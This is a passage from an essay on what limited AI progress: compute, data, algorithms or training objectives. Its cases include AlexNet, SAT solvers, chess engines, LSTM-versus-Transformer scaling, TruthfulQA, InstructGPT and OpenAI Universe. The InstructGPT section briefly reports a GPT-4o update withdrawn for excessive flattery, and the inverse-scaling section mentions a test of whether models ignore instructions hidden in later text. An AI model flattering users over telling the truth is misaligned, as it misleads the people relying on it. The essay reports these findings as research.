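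The lack of shortcuts cannot explain the slow years before 2012, because they made almost no difference at 18 layers and most earlier networks were shallower than that. Shortcuts became important only when researchers had enough compute and data to train deeper networks. Data could then become the limit again. On CIFAR-10, which has only 50,000 small training images, a residual network with 1,202 layers fitted the training images almost perfectly but misclassified 7.93% of the test images, compared with 6.43% for a 110-layer network.

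### Old methods on graphics chips

*Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, 2010) provides the most direct evidence that neural networks lacked computing power. The researchers asked whether deep networks really failed under ordinary backpropagation or only needed more training. They found no published attempt to train very large plain networks on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. A graphics chip (GPU) let them run the main calculations 40 times faster than an ordinary processor.

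The researchers' networks had no convolutional layers. As the number of weights rose from 1.3 million to 12.1 million, the error fell from 0.49% to 0.35%, just below the previous record of 0.39%, which had required a more complicated method. The largest network took 114.5 hours to train. At the stated speed-up, training it would have taken about 190 days on an ordinary processor of 2010. It would have taken more than ten years on one from the late 1990s, which the researchers estimated was at most a twentieth as fast.

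Jürgen Schmidhuber, one of the researchers, later wrote in *My First Deep Learning System of 1991 + Deep Learning Timeline 1962-2013* (2013) that the record was "made possible mainly by boosting computing power". *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs* (2011), by the same group, reported an error rate of 0.31% from combining several such networks.

The record reduced the number of mistakes in 10,000 digits from 39 to 35, a difference that could easily be chance. More importantly, it showed that a plain network trained by an old method could match elaborate ones. A network with nine hidden layers (layers between input and output) also learned, with an error of 0.44%, so vanishing gradients were not an absolute barrier. The choice of activation function helped, since its slope reached 1.14 instead of 0.25.

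Cireşan and colleagues added training data as well as compute. Their program rotated, stretched and bent the training digits afresh before every pass, so the network rarely trained on the same image twice. In earlier work, such changes cut the error rate of a network with a single hidden layer of 800 units from 1.6% to 0.7%. Moving from that network to the large one of 2010 halved the error, about the same proportional gain. Compute can produce extra data in this way because people know that bending a digit slightly doesn't change which digit it is.

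To make networks more capable, the compute also had to go into training. In the early 1990s, Bell Laboratories built a chip called ANNA that ran digit-reading networks about 500 times faster than the best workstations. According to LeCun, its accuracy was about the same. The weights had not changed, so the chip produced much the same answers sooner, as a faster machine would for an expert system.

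### ImageNet and AlexNet

Researchers lacked large datasets of photographs. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) reports that the common collections before 2009 had between 9,000 and 37,000 images. ImageNet, which Fei-Fei Li's group released in 2009, had over 3 million and later grew to 14 million. Li's team had calculated that students would need more than 18 years to select and label the images. Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online service that pays people for small tasks, cut that to two years, according to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*.

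From 2010 an annual contest tested programs on 1,000 of ImageNet's categories, with about 1.2 million training images. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives the winners' top-5 error, the share of images for which none of a program's five guesses was right:

| Year | Winner | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | A system without deep learning | 28.2% |
| 2012 | AlexNet | 16.4% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7% |
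| 2015 | ResNet, with residual connections | 3.57% |
| 2017 | SENet | 2.25% |

The 2011 winner barely improved on the 2010 result. Both winners used support vector machines, which learn to separate categories but usually rely on image features that people design. Li began to wonder whether ImageNet was too difficult for most algorithms. Entrants in 2010 and 2011 already had the images, so the data alone did not produce the jump in 2012.

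AlexNet was a convolutional network trained by backpropagation on two graphics chips. Understanding AI notes that its design differed little from LeCun's networks of the 1990s, but it had 60 million weights instead of 60,000. After 2012, error on the ImageNet contest fell by another factor of seven with the same training set, so all of that progress came from better networks and more compute.

Some of the delay came from neglect rather than missing inputs. Convolutional networks had set records in detecting pedestrians and dividing images into regions before 2012, but LeCun recalls that computer vision specialists largely ignored them. He thinks the free release of AlexNet's code was essential to changing their minds, because it let others reproduce the result.

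### Did datasets matter more than algorithms?

Alexander Wissner-Gross argued in Edge's *Datasets Over Algorithms* that a lack of good datasets had held back many of the main advances in AI. For six well-known successes, he counted the years since the publication of the key algorithm and since the release of the key dataset:

| Advance | Age of algorithm, in years | Age of dataset, in years |
|---|---|---|
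| Speech recognition, 1994 | 10 | 3 |
| Deep Blue, 1997 | 14 | 6 |
| Google's translation program, 2005 | 17 | 0 |
| IBM's quiz program Watson, 2011 | 20 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet, 2014 | 25 | 4 |
| DeepMind's Atari program, 2015 | 23 | 2 |
| Average | 18.2 | 2.7 |

The difference is striking, but all six cases are successes. A fair test would also include large datasets that brought no quick advance, and ImageNet would have looked like one in 2011. The dating method also biases the count toward datasets. It dates GoogLeNet's algorithm from the first convolutional networks, although GoogLeNet used a much later variant, but dates Watson's data from the latest update of sources such as Wikipedia, which had existed for a decade. Dating both algorithms and datasets from their latest versions would make most of the algorithms look new.

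Some short gaps are almost unavoidable because the dataset was also a test. Nobody could score well on ImageNet or the collection of Atari games before they existed. The choice of key dataset is also doubtful for Deep Blue. Wissner-Gross names a collection of 700,000 grandmaster games, but Deep Blue's designers had worked mainly on the evaluation function.

He mentions hardware only in passing and gives no dates for it. Deep Blue's extra chips were new in 1997, and AlexNet used graphics chips that had been practical for such work only since about 2007. By his reasoning, hardware would look like a limiting factor too. But researchers normally use fairly new machines, so the gap between hardware and success would usually be short whether or not compute was scarce. The count is good evidence that useful algorithms can exist for decades before they succeed, but it does not show whether a lack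 of data or of compute caused the delay.

### Could anyone have trained AlexNet in 1995?

A rough calculation suggests that AlexNet would not have been possible in 1995, even with a complete copy of ImageNet. LeNet 5 took 20 days to train on a workstation of the mid-1990s. AlexNet had a thousand times as many weights and about 21 times as many training images. If training time grows in proportion to both, AlexNet would have taken around 1,150 years on the same workstation. LeCun puts the speed of such machines at about 10 million operations per second, and that of the graphics chips behind the revival at about a trillion. That difference in speed would cut the training time to about four days.

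It is less clear how AlexNet would have performed with fast chips but only the older collections of photographs. With 30,000 images, it would have had 2,000 weights for each training image, compared with about 50 on ImageNet and one for LeNet 5. A high ratio does not always prevent good results, since the largest digit network of 2010 had about 200 weights per original image and still did well. But its program could distort digits to produce plausible new ones, whereas distorting a photograph of a poodle cannot produce one of a terrier. AlexNet could not have been trained with too little compute, but with too few photographs it would probably have trained and then recognised new images poorly.

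## What happens when old programs run on new machines?

Many programs from around 1995 still run, and running one on a new computer directly tests whether more compute would have helped it. Researchers have done this with logic solvers and chess programs, and they have also trained old and new language model designs side by side. Most of the old programs gained from faster hardware, but newer ones usually gained much more.

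### Six logic solvers on two computers

A logic solver tries to set the variables in a formula to true or false so that every condition holds. Each condition, called a clause, has a form such as "x is true or y is false". Engineers use these programs for tasks such as checking the designs of chips and software.

*A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (Fichte, Hecher and Szeider, 2020) tested six solvers on 200 such problems, using a 1999 computer with a 467 MHz processor and a 2019 computer running at 3 GHz. Each solver had 900 seconds and 512 megabytes of memory per problem.

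| Solver | Year | Solved on the 1999 computer | Solved on the 2019 computer | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp | 1996 | 73 | 76 | 3 |
| zChaff | 2001 | 48 | 71 | 23 |
| siege | 2003 | 37 | 93 | 56 |
| Glucose | 2016 | 106 | 188 | 82 |
| CaDiCaL | 2019 | 98 | 190 | 92 |
| MapleSat | 2019 | 77 | 195 | 118 |

Newer solvers gained more from the same change of computer. On the old machine, MapleSat solved only four more problems than Grasp, despite 23 years of progress in algorithms between them. On the new machine, it solved 119 more. Much of the improvement had come by 2008, since MiniSat, a solver from that year, solved 178 problems on the new machine.

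Different solvers succeed on different problems, so Fichte and colleagues also counted the problems that at least one solver in each group of three could solve:

| | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Three old solvers | 87 | 124 |
| Three new solvers | 124 | 198 |

Better hardware alone added 37 solved problems, and so did better algorithms alone. Together they added 111, which is 50% more than the two separate gains combined, so hardware and algorithms were complements. The true effect may be larger, because with both improvements the total reached 198, almost the whole test, which left little room for a higher score.

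Fichte and colleagues found no clear winner between hardware and algorithms, though algorithms had a slight advantage. Three years later, *The Silent (R)evolution of SAT* (Fichte, Le Berre and colleagues, 2023) cited the same experiment as evidence that algorithmic progress "dominates", a stronger claim than a tie at 124 can support.

### Why did Grasp gain so little?

Older solvers lacked a method called clause learning, which can matter far more than speed. Suppose a formula includes these four clauses:

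- a is false, or x is false, or y is true.
- a is false, or x is false, or y is false.
- a is false, or x is true, or z is true.
- a is false, or x is true, or z is false.

If a and x are both true, the first two clauses require y to be both true and false. If a is true and x is false, the last two require the same of z. So a must be false.

A backtracking solver, the standard kind in the early 1990s, guesses the value of one variable at a time and returns to its latest guess when it meets a contradiction. Suppose it guesses that a is true, makes 20 guesses about unrelated variables, and then reaches x, which has no value compatible with that first guess. It will change the last unrelated guess, meet the same contradiction, and may repeat this about a million times (2²⁰) before it reconsiders a. Each additional unrelated variable can double the number of repetitions, so a computer a thousand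 times faster could handle only ten more in the same time.

A clause-learning solver works out which guesses caused the contradiction. Here it adds the clause "a is false" to the formula and goes straight back to a.

The computer scientist Donald Knuth wrote solvers of both kinds in a uniform style, without tricks for particular hardware, which makes them a cleaner comparison. In Fichte and colleagues' test, his backtracking solver with look-ahead solved 15 problems on the old computer and 20 on the new one, while his clause-learning solver solved 31 and 98. Preprocessing, which simplifies the formula before the search begins, also made the faster computer more useful. Knuth's most basic backtracking solver solved at most six problems on either computer without a preprocessor, but with one it solved four on the old computer and 45 on the new one.

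Grasp introduced clause learning, so a lack of it can't explain why Grasp gained only three problems. According to Fichte, Le Berre and colleagues, the next big advance was Chaff, in 2001. Chaff needed much less work to update its records after each guess, and it concentrated on variables involved in recent contradictions. zChaff, a version of Chaff, gained 23 problems, so Grasp may have lacked a good rule for choosing what to try next. Testing this would require adding Chaff's rule to Grasp, much as Karpathy added modern techniques to the 1989 digit reader one at a time.

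Fichte and colleagues remark on Grasp's flat result but don't explain it, and it may have nothing to do with the algorithm. The memory limit is probably not the main cause. Both machines had the same limit of 512 megabytes, which learned clauses fill sooner on a faster machine, but some solvers did about equally well with twice the memory. The old code may also be responsible. The researchers had to modify several old solvers before modern software would compile them, and they used 32-bit versions because 64-bit versions often crashed or solved fewer problems. A program from 1996 may also contain an internal limit that stops it before the 900 seconds are over.

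The choice of problems may also matter. They came from competitions in 2009 and 2012, when Grasp was already more than a decade old. If 73 of them were easy for Grasp and most of the rest were far beyond it, even a much faster machine would have helped it solve few more. The increase in speed was also not enormous. The newer processor's clock ran 6.4 times as fast, though it also did more work in each tick. Grasp is therefore a measured case of more compute bringing almost no improvement, but nobody has established what was missing.

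### Old chess programs catch up, at a price

In 2014 the chess writer Albert Silver heard two strong players say that chess programs had improved over the previous ten years only because computers had become faster. In response, he arranged a match, described in *Komodo 8* (Silver, 2014). Komodo 8, a new program, ran on a smartphone and played Deep Shredder 10, a leading program of 2006, which ran on a desktop computer about 50 times faster. Komodo won four games and drew two. Six games is a small sample, and the company that published the result also sold Komodo, but if the players had been right, the phone should have lost heavily.

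*Measuring hardware overhang* (Hippke, 2020) estimated how slow a computer could be and still play chess at Garry Kasparov's level. Hippke limited the number of positions that Stockfish 8, a strong free program, could search in each game, then had it play slower copies of itself and a series of older programs, about 10,000 games in all. Stockfish 8's rating fell to Kasparov's 2850 at about 68 million instructions per second (MIPS), slightly less than the speed of a 486 processor that went on sale in 1994, three years before Deep Blue beat him.

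The 1994 figure is an estimate, because Hippke never ran the program on a 486. He used old benchmarks to convert positions searched to MIPS, and thought the conversion was probably accurate to within 20% and certainly to within 50%. The test also gave the program the same memory at every speed, which is unrealistic for the slowest machines. On hardware older than the 486, Stockfish's lead over the programs of the time shrank. Leela Chess Zero, which relies on a neural network, did worse on slow machines and needed about twice as much compute as Stockfish 8 to reach a rating of 3000.

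The opposite experiment, running an old program on a new machine, is harder. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (Hippke, 2021) first tried Rebel 6, from a family of programs that had been among the strongest of the 1980s and 1990s. It lost all 1,000 games against a current version of Stockfish. The modern computer may have made Rebel much stronger than it used to be, but the size of that gain can't be measured from games it always loses.

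Hippke then compared the 2013 and 2021 versions of Stockfish. The older version needed about 32 times as much compute (range 30 to 35) to play as well as the newer one. Over the same eight years, the processors Hippke chose for the comparison became about eight times faster at running Stockfish. Eight times the compute raised the old version's rating by 189 points, which is half the gap between the two versions on an independent rating list, or 30% of the larger gap that Stockfish's developers measured by playing versions against each other.

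The old version of Stockfish kept improving with more compute, gaining about 63 points per doubling. However, all these games lasted 30 seconds or less, and Hippke only assumed that longer games would give similar results. Some of the software improvement also came from training. Since version 12, Stockfish has used a small neural network to evaluate positions, and the 32-fold figure leaves out the compute used to train it.

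### When the gain itself grows

The factor of 32 is a compute-equivalent gain. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) defines this gain as a function of compute instead of a single number. If an old algorithm needs compute C to reach some level of performance, and a new one needs C/f(C), then f(C) is the new algorithm's gain at that level.

They measured how f changes with scale for two designs of language model. The older one is the LSTM, which carries what it has read in a memory of fixed size. The newer one is the Transformer, published in 2017, in which each token can draw directly on any earlier one. Gundlach and colleagues trained networks of both kinds, with up to 29 million parameters, on text from the web. They fitted a power law to the part of the loss above an assumed floor of 1.9:

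LSTM: loss − 1.9 = 39.7·C^(−0.067)

Transformer: loss − 1.9 = 86.2·C^(−0.093)

At a fairly high loss, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much training compute as the Transformer. At a lower loss, it needed 29 times as much. Extended to the amounts of compute in use in 2017, the curves give a factor of about 77. The two fitted formulas can be solved for other amounts, though with rounded exponents the results are approximate:

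| LSTM's compute (operations) | Transformer's compute for the same loss | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 1.4 × 10¹⁵ | 7 |
| 10¹⁸ | 3.9 × 10¹⁶ | 26 |
| 10²⁰ | 1.1 × 10¹⁸ | 94 |
| 10²² | 3.0 × 10¹⁹ | 340 |

The last two rows are far beyond anything the researchers trained.

A constant eightfold advantage equals three doublings of hardware speed. If speed doubles every two years, the old method will always be six years behind the new one. The delay keeps growing if the new method also gains more from each increase in compute. Each time a Transformer gets 100 times more compute, an LSTM needs about 600 times more to keep up. LSTM users would fall further behind, but this is not a stall, because their models would still improve.

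Ordinary algorithms show the same effect. *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (Sherry and Thompson, 2021) examined 113 families of algorithms from textbooks, each family solving one kind of problem. About half had hardly improved since their discovery. In the others, the gain was often greater on larger problems, because the newer algorithm's work grew more slowly with the size of the input. Algorithms for finding the nearest match to an item, for example, have improved by a factor of 15 for 100 items and about 4 million for 100 million items.

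Researchers can also easily overlook a method with a better slope. The two fitted curves, if extended to lower compute, cross at around 10¹³ operations, and below that the LSTM would be the better choice. The exact crossing point is unreliable, but Gundlach and colleagues point out that an algorithm could look worse in small experiments and still be better at scale. Researchers with little compute could therefore try the missing algorithm and reject it.

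The growing gap depends on the difference between two exponents, 0.067 and 0.093, each fitted with a margin of at most 0.001. Gundlach and colleagues worry more about their training settings, since researchers have spent years learning how to scale up Transformers and have published very little on scaling up LSTMs. Better settings might make the LSTM's curve steeper.

### Estimates for language models as a whole

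*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) had earlier reached a much larger figure from published results. It collected the scores of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 on standard collections of text, along with the models' sizes and amounts of training data, and estimated that the compute needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. At that rate, the compute needed would fall by a factor of about 22,000 from 2014 to 2023.

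Ho and colleagues estimated that the Transformer contributed a factor of 7.2, with a wide interval from 3.3 to 45.7. Their preferred formula assumes that a Transformer lowers the reducible loss by the same percentage at every scale, so it could not detect an advantage that grows with scale, as Gundlach and colleagues describe. Formulas with changing exponents fitted the data about as well, so the published results could not settle whether the advantage grows. Ho and colleagues also warned that no pair of models in their data showed a gain close to 22,000, and that some innovations might help only at large scale.

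Gundlach and colleagues tried to find the missing gains by experiment. In small models, all the improvements they tested came to a combined factor of 7.9, and estimates from other studies for improvements they couldn't test raised this to about 76. Their curves, extended to the compute budgets of 2023, give a total factor of 3,360. The change from LSTMs to Transformers accounts for a factor of 352, the later change from the Kaplan to the Chinchilla training recipe for 3.7, and everything else they included for only 2.6.

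The total is very uncertain. If the difference between the two exponents were 25% smaller or larger, the total could range from 485 to 35,860, even if the curves still matched the measured loss at 10¹⁶ operations. But if the explanation is right, much of the progress that seemed to come from a steady stream of new ideas came from one idea that became more valuable as compute budgets grew. A fixed Transformer design would seem to improve by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs just because developers trained it with more compute.

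Some of the apparent progress in algorithms may also have come from data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models on every combination of seven public training recipes and seven public text collections from 2019 to 2025. At 10¹⁹ operations, switching from the oldest text to the newest improved models as much as using 12 times the compute, and switching from the oldest recipe to the newest improved them as much as using 3.7 times the compute. Switching both was equivalent to 1.57 times the compute per year, or about 15 times over six years, which is less than the 44 times that multiplying the separate gains would give. The models were tiny by current standards, and Patel and Han think clean data may matter less to large ones.

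Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates that relaxing some of the assumptions behind such figures could change them almost tenfold. Agreement between studies is only weak evidence that they are right. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* notes that three well-known estimates put the halving time at six to eight months, but two of them concern the compute needed to train a model and the third the compute needed to run one.

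### Programs fitted to their machines

All these comparisons favour new programs on new machines, because programmers choose the methods and settings that work best on the computers they have. *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (Christiano, 2021) separates three sources of progress: better software, bigger computers, and software better adapted to bigger computers. To measure the third, Christiano proposed two measurements. The first is how little compute a new program needs to match an old program running on the old machine. The second is how much compute the old program needs to match the new program running on the new machine. Each gives a ratio of the old program's compute to the new program's. If the second ratio is much larger than the first, a lot of the apparent improvement in software is adaptation to bigger computers.

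The logic solver MapleSat won the 2019 solver competition, but on the 1999 computer it solved 29 fewer problems than Glucose. Fichte and colleagues suspect that its programmers had tuned it closely to modern hardware. The 2019 version of Lingeling, another solver, also did worse on the old computer, where it solved 13 fewer problems than the 2011 version. On the new computer, it solved two more.

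Programs written for faster machines appear at about the same time as the machines, so a historical correlation between computing power and performance can include software progress that the new machines made possible. This complicates statistics such as those in *The Importance of (Exponentially More)* (2022), which credits computing power with 49% to 94% of the improvement in several fields, including chess, Go and weather prediction.

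Even a small adjustment might make an old program do better on a new machine. The standard LSTM recipe of 2017 included dropout, which helps when training data is scarce. Gundlach and colleagues had plenty of text, and when they switched dropout off, the loss of a small LSTM fell from 6.5 to 5.9. If their fitted curve holds for a network that small, the change lowered the loss about as much as using eight times the compute would have, which is roughly the Transformer's whole advantage at the smallest scales they tested. Had they run the old recipe unchanged, they would have blamed the LSTM's design for loss that dropout caused. They also tuned the learning rate separately for each design, whereas the solvers and the old version of Stockfish ran unchanged.

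## When was the training objective the missing part?

A chess program searches for moves that win, and a logic solver searches for values that fit every condition. If extra compute improved these programs at all, it improved them at the task people cared about. Language models are different because developers first train them to predict text, mostly from the internet. More training compute improves the predictions, but an accurate prediction of what people would write can still be a bad answer to a question.

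Suppose that 70% of the web pages about smashing a mirror say it brings seven years of bad luck, and the other 30% say only that the glass breaks. If a model gives the first continuation a probability of p, its average loss on these pages is

loss = −0.7·ln p − 0.3·ln(1 − p)

| Model | p | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Small model that has hardly learned the superstition | 0.40 | 0.79 |
| Large model that matches the pages | 0.70 | 0.61 |
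| Model that mostly ignores the superstition | 0.05 | 2.11 |

If each model gives the answer it rates most likely, the small one is right and the large one is wrong. Training with this objective would also move the third model, the most truthful, toward the superstition.

### TruthfulQA

The mirror question comes from *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), a test of 817 questions that some people would answer falsely because of a common misconception. The smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-3 replied that a mirror is a piece of glass that reflects light. The largest, with 175 billion parameters, predicted seven years of bad luck. The best model answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for a person, and the largest models were generally the least truthful. In the GPT-Neo/J family, the largest model was 17% less truthful than one 60 times smaller.

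The scoring favoured small models, because "no comment" and true but irrelevant answers counted as truthful, and larger models gave more informative answers. But larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version, where they could not avoid the question. The choice of questions was also unfair to the largest GPT-3, because for 437 of the 817, the researchers had first discarded candidates that it consistently answered correctly. But GPT-Neo/J, which they did not use for this selection, showed the same decline. When they changed one to three words to turn the questions into ordinary trivia, larger models did better, so the misconceptions seem to have caused most of the decline, rather than the form of the questions.

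Lin and colleagues blamed the training objective, but the data is equally to blame, since a model trained to predict text without superstitions would be unlikely to produce them. It is also unclear whether GPT-3 had learned the right answers and lacked only an objective that rewarded giving them. A prompt that encouraged truthfulness made its answers more truthful, but did not significantly change the share that were both true and informative.

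Later results also favor changing how models are trained over scaling them up. OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023) found that GPT-4 was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA until OpenAI trained it on human feedback, which improved its score greatly.

### InstructGPT

OpenAI had first applied this kind of training to GPT-3 on a broad range of instructions in a project that Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe. About 40 contractors supplied the feedback, and the training had three steps:

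1. The contractors wrote good responses to prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. This took about 13,000 prompts.
2. For another 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked between four and nine responses from the models. A second model, the reward model, learned to give each response a score r that predicts these rankings.
3. The first model then generated responses to 31,000 prompts and adjusted its parameters to raise their scores, with a penalty for moving too far from its behaviour after step 1.

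The reward model turns a difference in scores into a probability:

probability that a person prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%.

The contractors preferred the responses of the resulting model, InstructGPT, to those of GPT-3, even when InstructGPT had 1.3 billion parameters and GPT-3 had 175 billion. When the two models were the same size, the contractors preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% if GPT-3 was prompted with examples of following instructions. By this measure, the new training improved responses more than making the model over 100 times larger did.

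But only part of this gain came from a new objective. Step 1 still trained the model to predict text, though different text, and the resulting model already beat GPT-3 with the best prompt. Steps 2 and 3 changed the objective, and people preferred the final 175-billion-parameter model to the step 1 version 73% of the time. Even that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the objective, because the later steps also used new prompts and rankings.

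Ouyang and colleagues also trained GPT-3 on two public collections of language tasks, with about a million examples from each. The resulting models did slightly worse than the one trained on the 13,000 prompts of step 1. The public tasks were mostly classification and questions with short answers, while customers mostly wanted open-ended writing and ideas. GPT-3 therefore lacked a particular kind of data as well as a new objective, and a larger amount of the wrong kind of data did not make up for the missing kind.

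People who had supplied no training data preferred InstructGPT about as often as the contractors who had, so the model had not just learned its trainers' tastes. But these preferences mainly measure how well a model does what people ask. The smallest InstructGPT was slightly less truthful than GPT-3 of the same size. The feedback training also lowered scores on some standard reading and translation tests until the researchers mixed in some of the original text-prediction training.

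OpenAI trained ChatGPT in a similar way later in 2022, and human feedback became a normal part of building chatbots. Training on this feedback can still reward the wrong answers, because people sometimes prefer a pleasing answer to a correct one. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made the model too flattering, and partly blamed a new reward based on users' ratings.

### The Inverse Scaling Prize

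*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes a public contest to find more tasks on which larger models do worse, with a top prize of $100,000. The organisers tested the entries on models trained with between 10¹⁸ and 10²³ operations. Of 99 entries, 11 won third prizes of $5,000, and none met the criteria for a higher prize. The organisers also had people check the answers, because a task that marks right answers as wrong can make larger models look worse. On each winning task, people agreed with at least 98% of the answers they checked.

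Many of the winning tasks are easy for people. In one, the model must copy a sentence that contains a typo, and larger models corrected the typo more often. In another, the prompt redefines π as 462 and includes a question that depends on the new value. In a third, the prompt gives examples of good bets that won and bad bets that lost, and the model must then judge a bet whose outcome does not match its quality.

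Some of these trends later reversed. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022), which appeared before the organisers' full report, tested larger models and found that performance on six of the 11 tasks fell at first and then rose. A task with negated questions, such as "Which of these is not a metal?", shows how this can happen. Suppose there are two options, a model would answer the ordinary question correctly with probability q, and it takes account of the "not" with probability s. Then

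accuracy = s·q + (1 − s)·(1 − q)

With invented values for three models, this gives:

| Model | q | s | Accuracy on negated questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Medium | 80% | 10% | 26% |
| Large | 95% | 90% | 86% |

The medium model does worse than chance because it has learned the facts but not how to handle negation. Someone who tested only the small and medium models would conclude that scale was making performance worse.

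More training compute eventually raised performance on those six tasks without a new objective, so the objective was not a bottleneck in the sense used here. The organisers had picked the tasks because performance fell with scale on the models of the time, so some reversals are unsurprising. McKenzie and colleagues also found the opposite reversal on a task that tests whether models ignore instructions hidden in later text, where performance first improved with scale and then declined.

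*Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* reports that a single worked example in the prompt made the trend on all 11 tasks either U-shaped or flat. Adding intermediate reasoning steps turned many of the U-shaped trends into steady improvement. This suggests that the models were often able to do the task but lacked information about what it required. But someone had to write examples for each task, which is only possible when people already know where a model goes wrong.

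### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

The reasoning models released since late 2024 write out intermediate steps before they answer, so they can use more compute at run time. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) describes tasks designed to make longer reasoning reduce accuracy. In one, models had to count an apple and an orange in a question padded with irrelevant probabilities. The answer is two, but some models got it wrong more often when they reasoned for longer. In another, models predicted students' grades from their habits. Longer reasoning led some models to rely less on hours of study, which was a good predictor, and more on weaker predictors such as sleep. Giving the models worked examples largely corrected this.

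The researchers found no such decline on standard arithmetic tests and little on the old prize tasks, so the problem does not affect all reasoning tasks. They suggest that training may accidentally encourage models to use extra run-time compute badly. Tests on finished models can't confirm this, because they do not change the training.

*Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) changed the training objective for models that answer questions about sound. In an untrained model, accuracy fell sharply as the reasoning got longer. After ordinary reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward, accuracy fluctuated without a clear benefit from longer reasoning. When the researchers also rewarded the quality of the reasoning, accuracy rose to 76.5%, and it reached 77.1% with a penalty for overthinking.

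This is better evidence for a faulty objective than the results on TruthfulQA, because the reward was the main thing that changed. But the best model peaked at only about 35 to 40 tokens of reasoning, roughly two sentences. The new reward prevented longer reasoning from doing harm over the range tested, but this doesn't show that accuracy would keep rising with more run-time compute.

### OpenAI Universe

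In December 2016 OpenAI released Universe, a platform on which programs called agents could learn to use a computer by trial and error. An agent received the pixels on the screen and sent back keystrokes and mouse movements. According to OpenAI, the first release included more than 1,000 games, websites and other environments, though only some gave the agent a reward. Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, told MIT Technology Review that its most important product would be general-purpose algorithms that could apply experience from many fields to a new problem. Clark (2016), who worked at OpenAI, wrote in *Issue 19* of a newsletter that the field's new battleground was "environments and computation, rather than static datasets".

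Universe did not produce such algorithms. In *The Second Half* (2025), the AI researcher Shunyu Yao writes that OpenAI used reinforcement learning to master the video game Dota but "never came close" to solving computer use. Agents trained in one environment also did not transfer to others.

The objective was right here, since an agent that completed a task had done what people wanted. But an untrained agent almost never completed one. Suppose a form requires ten correct actions in a row, with 50 possible actions each time. An agent that acts at random succeeds about once in 10¹⁷ attempts, so even on a computer a thousand times faster, it would probably never get a reward. If the agent already has an 80% chance of choosing each action correctly, it succeeds about once in nine attempts and can learn from the results.

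Yao argues that the missing part was prior knowledge, which language models later acquired from text. But in his early work, an agent built on the language model GPT-2 still needed millions of steps to improve at a single text-based game and did not transfer to new ones. He thinks agents began to generalise when they could also reason in words before acting. Andrej Karpathy, who had worked on a web-browsing agent within Universe, similarly told Patel in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (2025) that the rewards were too sparse and that the project should have waited for language models.

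Both men were looking back after language models had succeeded, and a later experiment complicates their account. In *World of Bits* (2017), Shi, Karpathy and colleagues proposed training web agents to use a keyboard and mouse, and collected 17 hours of human demonstrations. Agents that only imitated these demonstrations solved just 5% more tasks than one acting at random. In *A Data-Driven Approach for Learning to Control Computers* (2022), Humphreys, Raposo and colleagues returned to the same approach with about 6,300 hours of demonstrations on an extended set of 104 tasks. Their agent learned from both imitation and rewards, and it matched the average human score without a pretrained language model.

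The researchers also varied the amount of data. With a thousandth of the demonstrations, about six hours, the agent did no better than with rewards alone, but its performance kept improving as they added more, up to the full dataset. So human demonstrations could supply the missing knowledge, at least on these tasks. But the tasks were short and used scripted instructions, and the agent's score fell by 75% without a text description of each page's contents. The experiment does not show that demonstrations alone would produce an agent that could handle unfamiliar websites.

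More compute probably mattered too. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new agent moves its 2017 vision for AI closer to reality* reports that OpenAI staff saw their ChatGPT agent as a successor to World of Bits. One team member, Issa Fulford, said a model had to be able to complete basic tasks before reinforcement learning could help. Another, Casey Chu, estimated that training compute had grown about 100,000-fold since 2017. Prior knowledge explains how an agent could begin to benefit from that compute, but the agent's success cannot show how much prior knowledge and compute each contributed.

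### Plateaus in artificial evolution

Researchers who simulate evolution have met a similar problem without any human data. In Tierra, which the ecologist Thomas Ray created around 1990, small programs copy themselves in a computer's memory, with occasional mutations. Programs that copy themselves faster become more common. Ray's first program had 80 instructions. It soon had descendants of about 45 instructions that could not copy themselves on their own and, like parasites, used their neighbours' code to do so. Later, self-copying programs with as few as 22 instructions appeared.

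Ray had hoped that more complex programs would keep evolving, but running the simulation for longer did not produce them. One explanation is that short programs take less time to copy, so selection favours simplicity. Russell Standish tested this in *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution* (2003) by running a version of Tierra that removed the advantage of being short. The programs grew longer, but he found no increase in their complexity, so that advantage can't be the whole explanation.

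Avida, a related system from 1993, can reward programs with extra processor time for performing logical operations. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Complex Features* (2003), Richard Lenski and colleagues rewarded nine operations, giving more time for harder ones. The hardest, which checks whether two inputs are equal, evolved in 23 of 50 populations. When they rewarded only that operation, it evolved in none of 50. Rewards for simpler operations helped programs reach the hardest one, much as prior knowledge would help an agent fill in a form.

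Those rewards also set a limit, because a population that performs all nine operations can still become faster at them but gets no reward for a tenth. Researchers could keep adding operations by hand, but then the new complexity would come from the researchers. An environment in which organisms continually create new problems for one another might remove that need. Nobody has established which change would let complexity keep growing with longer runs, so it remains a conjecture that the objective was the limit here.

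## Have language models run short of anything but compute?

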